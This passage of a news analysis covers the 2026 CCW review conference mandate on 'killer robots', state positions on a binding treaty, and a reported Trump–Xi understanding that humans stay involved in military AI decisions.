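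In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject. According to Anews, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, the committee had passed a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That text asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The larger vote shows broad support for negotiations, but a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige states to join them, and some of the 163 may not have wanted a binding treaty.

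The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, agreed that states should "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The two-year mandate allows the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

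Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate", and reports that "develop" replaced it. States must also work by consensus, so one country could still block the result in 2028.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to news agency RBC-Ukraine's summary of The Guardian's report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

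Russia led the resistance, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had sought consensus. The United States nevertheless opposed binding rules, as did Israel. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Americans had also proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timeline, saying states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

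Opposition to binding rules extended beyond Russia and the United States. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet Germany's governing parties had promised in 2021 to seek a binding ban. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one. China's support might not lead to strict rules, however, because its definition of an unacceptable weapon covers very little.

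The new mandate is stronger than the one set by the previous review conference in 2021. Governments then agreed only to consider proposals and possible measures during ten days of meetings in 2022. They now have two years and are supposed to produce an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

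Some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban could then write a strict treaty without Russia's consent, but Russia would not have to join it. Staying in the CCW keeps the main military powers in the negotiations but lets each of them veto the rules.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two leaders had met in Shenzhen that week, but no written statement released after their talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

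Bessent's words leave it unclear how much human control the agreement requires. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then described the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an air campaign would satisfy the second version even if drones selected every target. The first is stricter, but it is unclear whether one drone's attack on one aircraft would be a major action.

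The understanding could still be useful if officials turned it into specific commitments, such as which decisions a person must make when a link fails. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that governments should work on these before paying "a terrible price". In Geneva, American delegates mentioned that the two presidents had discussed human control but did not accept a binding treaty.
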